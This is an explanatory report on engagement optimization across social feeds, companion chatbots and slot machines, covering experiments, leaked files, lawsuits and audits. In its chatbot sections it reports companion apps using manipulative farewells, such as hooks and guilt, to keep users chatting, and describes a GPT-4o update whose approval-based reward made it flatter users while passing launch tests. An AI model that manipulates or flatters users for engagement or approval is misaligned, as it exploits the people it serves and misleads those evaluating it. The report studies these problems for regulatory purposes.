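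These are percentages of goodbyes, not of conversations. De Freitas and colleagues also examined three other sets of chatbot conversations and found that 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations contained a goodbye. If the same rates applied to the five apps, a manipulative farewell would occur in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. People who use companions most would see more of them, since goodbyes were much more common in long conversations.

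The audit cannot show why the apps behaved this way. On three of them, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover may beg the user to stay regardless of what its operator optimizes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists engagement objectives, training data and the wish to make characters believable among the possible causes of harmful companion behaviour, but presents these links as hypotheses. Chai, which had rewarded replies that kept people writing, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps in the audit, although its training may have changed since 2023.

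To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion replied with a randomly selected answer, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the answers and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Answer to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
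|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper summarizes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that figure counts messages, which started from almost none. The largest increase in time spent was 82 seconds. Some of the extra engagement was probably politeness, because the neutral answer closed the conversation while the other answers gave people something to reply to. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative answer, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

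Enjoyment did not explain any of the increases, but curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. That hook resembles the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which keeps people going without making them better off. The hook worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation.

The hook was also the only tactic that had a large effect without a significant increase in people's intention to quit. An operator that tested all five tactics on its users would therefore probably drop the clingy and threatening answers and keep the hook. Customers' displeasure may remove the crudest manipulation without regulation, but not the most effective kind. A legal ban on emotional manipulation would have to cover friendly hints as well as obvious threats.

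The experiment measured one paid session, so it can't show whether such farewells bring people back the next day or harm them over time. Staying an extra minute and a half is trivial if it happens once, but it could matter to someone who tries to stop chatting at 2 a.m. every night.

### Several weeks with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI, ran a longer trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

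People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Yet at the same level of use, people with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people with text, though these advantages faded among heavier users. This is some evidence that a more engaging design need not be worse for users. But voice increased use, so comparing people at the same level of use leaves out part of its effect and loses some of the protection that random assignment gives against confounding.

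People assigned to have personal conversations with the chatbot became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on it.

The trial's most worrying result is a correlation. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly across the group, but every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

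A British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming emotions and showing interest in the user. Adding this pattern makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. They made five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and randomly assigned 2,028 adults to them. Participants had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

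At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four. The gap in attachment widened instead, with sadness at the end of conversations six points higher for the warm versions and growing faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions were also about six points more interested in future AI companionship. They did not find the warm versions more helpful.

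Operators often train chatbots on ratings collected after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing, so the ratings overstate how much people will like that warmth a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Random changes in both ratings would produce this pattern in about a quarter of people, so the 23% is weak evidence on its own. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

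Despite the stronger attachment, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, where the average difference was zero (±0.05 standard deviations), or on loneliness and social contact. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had used the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect, but that comparison was not randomized.

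The strength of the added pattern is a design parameter, so a regulator could in principle cap it. But attachment was strongest at the moderate setting of +0.5 and lower at +1, because people disliked excessive warmth. A cap at +0.5 would still allow the setting that creates the most attachment, and might lead an operator to choose it. A maximum stake on a gambling machine doesn't have this problem, since a lower stake always means a lower expected loss per spin. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to +0.28, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

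### Evidence of benefits

Some experiments have found that companion chatbots help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes recent work in which talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. Structured mental health programmes that used chatbots also reduced anxiety, and lonelier people benefited more. De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, also worked on the loneliness research.

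These benefits may not last. In a trial by Guingrich and Graziano, 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, but a trial of this size could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.4 standard deviations.

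Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and Fang and colleagues compared voices and topics, so neither trial could establish whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano came closer by comparing chatbot use with word games, but the games may have benefits of their own.

The warmth that makes a companion habit-forming may also make it comforting. In the British trial, the warm versions made people feel more understood, by ten points on a 100-point scale, and feeling heard seems to be why companions relieve loneliness. A rule against warmth could therefore take away a real but temporary benefit. Rules against manipulative farewells have a smaller downside, because users don't seem to enjoy such farewells.

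### The people averages leave out

No trial has randomly assigned real users to a companion trained for retention and then measured their wellbeing over several months. The trials that measured wellbeing varied the chatbot's voice, topic or warmth, and participants used it for a few minutes a day. They suggest that an ordinary adult who talks briefly to a friendly chatbot is unlikely to suffer much harm.

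That is compatible with serious harm to a few people, which the simulations by Williams and colleagues would predict. As with feeds, an average can hide such harm. A drop of a full standard deviation among 2% of users in the British trial would have affected only about 40 people, too few to show up in its averages. The researchers also monitored everyone's welfare throughout.

Studies of existing companion users include more people who are deeply involved, but can't establish causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with other people, which in turn predicts lower wellbeing. People with little contact may also seek out a companion.

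Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and looked for signs of addiction in users' descriptions of their companions. Posts about companions that acted as romantic partners often described using them to manage moods (38%) or being strongly attached to them (15%). Disruption to users' lives appeared more often in posts about companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). The researchers inferred these signs from the posts without diagnosing anyone, and people who post about a companion are not typical of those who use one. The results are still a reason to be cautious about rules that cover only romantic companions.

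Some users seem to benefit and become dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues identifying a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. It also cites a study of emotional dependence on Replika by Laestadius and colleagues, in which users reported intense loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended the relationship. A regulator that forced a sudden change in a companion's personality could hurt the people it was trying to protect, a risk that did not arise when Norway removed its slot machines.

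## What company records and usage data show

Operators have sometimes changed what a live feed or chatbot maximizes, or limited how people could use it, without researchers randomizing the change. Leaked files, company statements, court exhibits and usage data record some of these cases. These sources are usually worse than experiments for measuring effects, but they can show why an operator made a change and how it responded to bad results.

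### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse wellbeing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

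The company called its new objective "meaningful social interactions". Under its internal point system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes and two significant comments earned 160 points, while a post with 20 likes and ten significant comments earned 320, even if the commenters were insulting each other.

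BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Experiments on individual users miss this kind of response by publishers and parties.

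Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and in tests that August the ranking change mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users told the company that their feeds had got worse. Theory predicts this result when an operator optimizes a measure that only partly tracks welfare, though surveys over one summer can't separate the effect of the ranking from other influences on people's opinion of Facebook.

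Among other fixes, staff proposed removing a boost for posts predicted to draw comments or shares further down a long chain of reshares. Early tests reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health information. When a team leader proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it had a "material tradeoff" with the interactions measure, according to the leader's memo. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

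### The price of an angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook counted an angry emoji as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from September 2020. By 2019, company data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, but executives rejected proposals to lower the emoji's weight that year.

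People clicked the angry emoji about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even with each angry reaction counted as five likes, these reactions would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. The extra weight mattered because angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts, so a regulator looking only at totals would probably have dismissed it.

After Facebook set the angry emoji's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, so executives had apparently protected very little user activity by delaying the change. But the published account doesn't include the size of the improvement. The result also can't be attributed to the angry emoji alone, because Facebook made related changes as part of the same adjustment, including raising the weight of "love" and "sad" to two likes.

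The files also describe how Facebook demoted some suspect posts by halving their scores, a safeguard that failed for the highest-scoring posts. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high would put a post at the top of any feed. A legal duty to halve the scores of harmful posts would have failed in the same way for the posts the system was promoting most.

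### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

Facebook kept its new objective for years after staff raised concerns. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025, so its records contain little about long-term effects. They do show in some detail how a company can test a model and miss the problem.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. OpenAI believes that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval is given a weight of 0.2 and added to the main score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering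 reply scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10, although nobody has told the model to flatter. The company's statement reports no test of the ratings signal on its own.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. This comparison was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on the kind of approval the model had just learned to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user data and launched it.

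After the complaints, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old version. An operator can therefore change a chatbot's behaviour for every user within hours, so emergency orders from a regulator are more practical for chatbots than for gambling machines in pubs.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to add a trial phase for volunteers, and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch even when user tests look good. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This change should help somewhat, since Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot fades over a month. But people who depend on a chatbot may also say they are satisfied with it, so the new measure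 could reward dependence.

### Restrictions on Replika and Character.AI

Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Many users protested that their companion had become a stranger. A study led by De Freitas found that users who felt the companion's identity had changed tended to mourn the old one and think less of the new one. In March, Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before February.

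These reactions confirm that users were attached, but they are weaker evidence that the change was a mistake. The people who post about a loss are those who felt it most, and distress in the first weeks doesn't show how people were doing six months later. The partial reversal suggests that an operator may not keep a restriction its paying customers hate unless a rule requires it.

Character.AI made a larger change for a group that brings in less subscription money. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chat to two hours a day and then lower the limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. They had a few weeks' notice, while Replika's users had none. A fall in teenage chat on Character.AI would not by itself show that the restriction worked, because some teenagers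 may have claimed to be adults or moved to another app.

### Exhibits about Meta's targets

Character.AI acted while families were suing it over teenagers' deaths. Lawsuits have also made many internal documents public, particularly from Meta, but court records vary in what they establish. A complaint states what one side alleges. An exhibit shows what someone at the company wrote, but not whether the writer was right or the company acted on it. A verdict decides liability in one case, and a higher court can overturn it.

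Court exhibits show that Meta set explicit goals for the time users spent on its platforms. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that jurors in a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 saw a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time by 12% the following year. WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* describes another document with a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. A 2016 email shown at a later trial in Oakland called "teen time spent" Instagram's overall company goal, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

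Zuckerberg said in Los Angeles that Meta no longer has goals for time spent. Fortune (2026) reports that in a deposition for a New Mexico case, he conceded having set such goals for teenagers early on but rejected the word "addictive". The Los Angeles plaintiffs also produced internal "milestones" for raising average daily use beyond 40 minutes, and according to Quartz, the two sides argued over whether these counted as goals.

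A company can truthfully say it has no target for time spent and still optimize for engagement. In 2018 Facebook adopted an objective that it expected to reduce time spent, but it still judged the result by comments and daily users. A rule against targets for time spent would therefore leave companies free to optimize for other measures of engagement.

Other exhibits concern what Meta knew about harm. In a 2021 internal survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 21% reported negative social comparison during a single week on the platform, and 13% reported unwanted sexual advances. In Oakland, the states cited a survey in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps, and Meta cited the 41% in the same survey who felt positive. Neither figure measures how those teenagers would have felt without the apps.

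Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who testified for the states, called Meta "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". If he is right, a regulator that set a measure of harm could expect Meta to lower that measure, though not necessarily by reducing the harm itself.

### What the courts decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). TikTok and Snap had settled the Los Angeles case before the trial (Education Week, 2026).

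The Los Angeles award was $6 million. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) says the finding concerned services designed to be addictive. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports Meta's appeal in July.

In August, a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026) and imposed safety measures for five years (Sinkewicz, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, 2026). The ruling goes further than the feed experiments, whose averages could hide harm to a minority, but it can't supply the missing estimate of how large the harm is.

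The Oakland trial ended without a ruling because Meta settled in August 2026 with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge has since approved the deal. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and no court weighed the Oakland exhibits.

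Meta's settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The limit covers Facebook and Instagram together (GBH, 2026), so a teenager can't get around it by switching between them, but could still switch to TikTok. If rival platforms accept similar terms, Meta's limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on rivals, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Both sides evidently took seriously the risk that teenagers would move to other platforms, although Meta also gains if its competitors face the same limits.

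The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll or change what the default feed maximizes, but it gives teenagers the option of a feed without personalized ranking. Few people turn on such options, so this feed may reach few teenagers, whereas Meta must hide like counts from all of them. The time limits may cost Meta more than the payments, which total at most $17.1 billion over ten years. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so an average year's payments would be less than 1% of that.

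The chatbot death cases have put less evidence before juries. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility. The chat logs quoted in such complaints can show what a chatbot wrote to one person, but it would take training records and test results to explain why.

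### China's limits on playing time

Meta's daily limit resembles one that China imposed on video games. From November 2019, game companies had to limit people under 18 to 1.5 hours of play a day, or three on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the 2019 rule reduced heavy play, using records of about seven billion hours of play. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track players. They covered 2.4 billion player profiles in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the rule took effect. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of the week. At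 reviewers' suggestion, they later made the same comparison for the 2021 rule.

| Rule | Heavy play, before and after | Average hours per week, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.77% and 0.88% | 1.64 and 1.76 |
| 2021 | 0.44% and 0.59% | 1.29 and 1.51 |

Play rose slightly in both cases. The rules probably didn't cause the rise, since heavy play grew by as much or more in countries such as Belgium, Russia and Sweden during the same weeks of 2019. Chinese accounts showed no significant change compared with accounts elsewhere in East Asia. The researchers also found no fall in heavy play among 10,000 profiles that were active every week.

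But the data contain no ages, and most players were probably adults. Zendle and colleagues cite a figure from Tencent, China's largest games company, that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. That was after the rule took effect, so the share may have been higher before. If the share was the same in the Unity data and every minor had stopped playing, average playing time would have fallen from 1.64 hours to about 1.54. A 7% increase in adults' play would have offset that fall. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds of heavy play as practically important. By the same standard, a fall would have to halve the odds, which a rule affecting so few players could hardly do.

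Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. They suggest that children could have borrowed an adult's account or switched from Tencent's games to those of thousands of small developers that never checked ages. Unity's records mainly cover small developers, so if children did switch, the rule might have worked at the largest companies and still shown no effect in this data.

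By contrast, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which studied adolescents themselves, found that most complied with the stricter 2021 rule and that gaming time fell among all players, not only heavy ones. The Unity study is therefore good evidence that the 2019 rule did not transform gaming as a whole, but weak evidence about the minors it targeted. The main lesson for Meta's two-hour limit is that its effect depends on rival apps and on age checks, since the limit does nothing for a 14-year-old whose account gives an age of 19.

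### How far to trust a company's own files

Usage data like Unity's cover nearly everyone but don't show motives. Internal files can show motives, but a leaker or a lawyer selects them. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would get about 250 results showing statistically significant harm on any one measure even if none of the changes it tested had any effect. A plaintiff who could search all the experiments could show a jury many such results, and the company could find about as many showing benefits.

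A result chosen in this way can't establish how large an effect is, but it is much better evidence of what the company knew and how it responded. The memo about Zuckerberg's "material tradeoff" shows which of the two measures had priority when they conflicted, whether or not the proposed fix would have made Facebook less angry. It can't show how often such conflicts arose, or whether operators that haven't faced lawsuits or leaks behave any better.

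## Whether an audit can show what a system optimizes

Lawsuits revealed Meta's targets for how much time people spent on its platforms, but only years after staff had set them. A regulator enforcing a rule on objectives would need to learn much sooner what an operator was optimizing. Gambling regulators inspect machines before anyone plays them, so their procedure is a natural model.

### How a slot machine gets approved

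The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2023) requires a gambling machine to return an average of at least 75% of every type of wager, decide results by chance, skill or both, and display the rules and results accurately. A licensed manufacturer submits the program, the source code for anything specific to gambling, and images of the reels and prize tables. It also states under penalty of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the machine meets these standards.

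An independent laboratory then inspects and certifies the machine. The state's own laboratory may ask for two working models and take them apart. The state can also order a casino trial of up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer may not modify the machine without permission. After final approval, any change to the program that determines wins and losses also needs approval.

Inspectors still have to check that the machine in the casino runs the approved program. They commonly use a software signature, a short code calculated from the program file. Changing a single character of the file changes the signature, so an inspector can recalculate it on the casino floor and compare it with the one on record.

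Nevada also prohibits machines from altering any of their functions in response to the share of money they have actually kept. A machine therefore can't adjust itself to reach a revenue target, and the program that the laboratory tested stays fixed. But a machine may use facts about a player, such as how often they spend money, to decide which games to offer, so the rules allow a simple recommender system.

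The rules on modifications are stricter about a game's mathematics than about its presentation. They exempt graphics, sound and animation unless players need them to understand the game. A manufacturer could apparently make the sound after a partial loss more cheerful without seeking approval, although such sounds are among the features that misled players in experiments.

The laboratories also need supervision. Gaming Laboratories International agreed to pay Nevada $150,000 for approving a wagering system without doing the required tests (Roedel, 2018, *Nevada Gaming Commission Fines New Jersey-Based Company $150,000*).

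### The sheet that records a game's mathematics

A manufacturer describes the mathematics of each game in a probability accounting report, or PAR sheet. The sheet lists the symbols on each reel and the prize for each combination, so anyone who has it can calculate the return to player exactly.

Without the sheet, a tester has to play the machine to measure its average return. The game Dolphin Treasure has 35.64 million possible outcomes, and the Australian Institute of Family Studies calculates that going through them once, at five seconds a spin, would take 5.6 years. Estimating the return takes less time. Assuming the return on a spin has a standard deviation of five times the stake, a tester needs about 960,000 spins, or 56 days of continuous play at that pace, to estimate the average return to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

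Ordinary players are very unlikely to detect even large differences in slot machines' returns. Ontario's regulator approves identical-looking games with different returns. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon obtained the PAR sheets for some Ontario games through a freedom of information law. *Government Sanctioned “Tight” and “Loose” Slot Machines* (Harrigan and Dixon, 2010) used such sheets to simulate 2,000 newcomers playing a version of one game that returned either 85% or 98% of the money bet, until they had lost $100. The typical player's experience differed little between the versions, although the house edge was 7.5 times as large in the 85% version.

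Australian regulators rely on private laboratories to certify that each game complies, so they neither scrutinize PAR sheets directly nor keep them, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies. Researchers would need those documents to study how games affect players. Victoria checks results by comparing the money staked with the money returned across all of a venue's machines over a year. This check needs no access to the software, but it could miss a machine that pays too little if the others make up for it.

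### Nevada's near-miss dispute

In 1988 Nevada officials were examining 15,000 machines from the Japanese-owned company Universal, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, a later Los Angeles Times article, describes the hearing that followed. Universal's software made jackpot symbols appear on the pay line, the line that decides the result, much more often than random selection would have, but the machines paid out no more often than others.

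An official argued that a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting symbols. A hypothetical player who sees a jackpot symbol on the pay line once in ten spins on each of three reels would infer that all three will line up once in 1,000 spins. But if the software adds jackpot symbols to spins that have already lost, the real odds might be one in 10,000.

Universal's lawyer replied that competitors already showed near misses above and below the pay line. A competitor's lawyer admitted this but said his company hadn't "toyed with the pay line". The commission voted 4 to 1 against Universal, which had to alter nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines. Casinos could legally keep using the machines until they were altered.

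The payouts were normal, so payout records would not have exposed the feature. Someone who recorded thousands of spins could have noticed that jackpot symbols appeared too often for the number of jackpots, but would have had to examine the software to learn why. The decision stopped only one way of producing near misses, and manufacturers could still weight the reels so that a jackpot symbol often stopped just above or below the line.

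### Where the objective of a feed or chatbot can be

The Nevada officials had one program to examine, whereas an engagement objective can be in any of four places. Only one of these, the ranking weights, is part of the program that serves the user.

| Place | What it favours | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss or reward model | Predictions or replies that score well in training | Training code, training data and the reward model |
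| Ranking weights | Posts likely to draw certain reactions | The values in use on the live system |
| Launch metric | Versions that do well in tests on users | Test results and records of launch decisions |
| Staff targets | Projects that raise a chosen number | Planning documents and bonus rules |

The training loss is the error that a model learns to reduce. In a feed like X's, it is the error in predicting users' reactions, so an inspector who looked only at the training would conclude that the system optimizes accurate prediction. In a chatbot, the inspector has to find out whose choices or reactions the reward model learned from.

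The metric a company uses to decide which changes to launch can make a system engagement-optimizing even if nothing in its code refers to engagement. Suppose a company tests 200 changes in a year, and their effects on time spent vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the company measures these effects precisely and launches the half that raise time spent, each launch adds 0.08% on average, and all 100 add about 8%.

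Staff targets influence which changes employees think to test. Instagram employees with a goal for "teen time spent" would have looked for ways to raise it whatever the ranking formula contained. As with Meta's AI characters, a rule that covers only one of these places leaves the others unregulated.

### Removing watch time from a ranking score

Fixing the ranking weights by law may achieve little, even within the ranking formula. Suppose a video app scores each video by adding its predicted watch time in minutes to ten times the probability of a comment, and a law then bans watch time from the score. The numbers in this table are invented.

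| Video | Watch time (minutes) | Chance of a comment | Old score and rank | New score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged family row | 3.0 | 12% | 4.2 (1st) | 1.2 (1st) |
| Celebrity feud | 2.5 | 9% | 3.4 (2nd) | 0.9 (3rd) |
| Political taunt | 2.0 | 10% | 3.0 (3rd) | 1.0 (2nd) |
| Cooking lesson | 2.2 | 3% | 2.5 (4th) | 0.3 (5th) |
| Friend's holiday clip | 0.8 | 5% | 1.3 (5th) | 0.5 (4th) |
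| Local news | 0.9 | 2% | 1.1 (6th) | 0.2 (6th) |

Of the 15 pairs of videos, 13 stay in the same order, and the same three videos remain in the top three. The cooking lesson, which people watch without commenting, drops a place, and the political taunt rises one. The operator has obeyed the law, but the feed has barely changed, and the change is arguably for the worse.

How much of an ordering survives depends on the correlation between the two scores. If both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in the same order is:

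share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Two unrelated scores rank half of all pairs of items in the same order by chance. That share rises to 70% at a correlation of 0.6 and to 80% at 0.8.

An operator can also combine several permitted signals to imitate the banned one. Suppose comments and shares each have a correlation of 0.6 with watch time and 0.2 with each other. Ranking by comments alone puts 70% of pairs of items in the same order as watch time would, and the best combination of the two signals raises this to 78%. An operator with dozens of signals might come even closer. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid operators from choosing the remaining weights to reproduce watch time, and inspectors would need records of how the operator chose them.

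*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulation of X's feed. The study rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and tested ways to reduce the extra exposure it gave to posts linking to unreliable sources. Changing the weights did little and sometimes made matters worse, because the score adds up predicted reactions, so many likes can make up for few replies. It worked better to give a post its full score only if the system predicted enough replies and quotes, regardless of predicted likes.

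Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, which seems generous because many replies on X are angry. X has also cut the weight of a reply, from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in the weights it published in 2026. But their reasoning about adding signals together applies to any signals. A regulator who wants to stop a high score on one signal from making up for a low score on another should consider a condition that every post must meet, although Goodhart's law applies to that condition too.

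### What outsiders can learn about a feed

Researchers without a company's help often create test accounts that differ in one respect, such as time spent on certain videos, and compare their feeds. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites one such study, which found a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new X accounts during the 2024 US election. Test accounts can show that a feed responds to watch time, but not whether the operator wants to maximize watch time or uses it to stop recommending videos that people abandon.

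Reading a system's source code might show what it optimizes, but researchers rarely get the chance. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had inspected source code, and that study was not about a recommender system. They tried this with the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had published by September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they reached either an explanation or something X had left out.

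They found 13 such gaps in code that was connected to the feed. One was the 30 ranking weights, which the release set to zero because the real values were stored elsewhere. The code therefore showed which reactions X predicted, but not how much each one counted in the ranking. The release also contained leftover code from 2023 that the newer feed no longer used. An auditor who didn't check for this could easily have accused X of practices it had abandoned.

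X's treatment of paying users shows how a preference can become harder to inspect. The 2023 code multiplied the score of an author with a paid blue checkmark by four for followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input. The release did not include the model, so it does not show whether the model learned to favour, disfavour or ignore paying authors. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann similarly argues that X's owner no longer needs programmers to write his preferences into the code if the model can learn that anger holds attention.

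X published a rewritten system in January 2026, still without the weights or training data. One researcher told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that the release had the code but not the model needed to run it. The August release added the weights, and X's head of product said people could now run the ranker outside the company, according to Slashdot. An auditor could then change one feature of a post and see how its score changes. But nobody outside X can take a signature from its servers, as an inspector can from a casino machine, to confirm that the live feed uses the same model.

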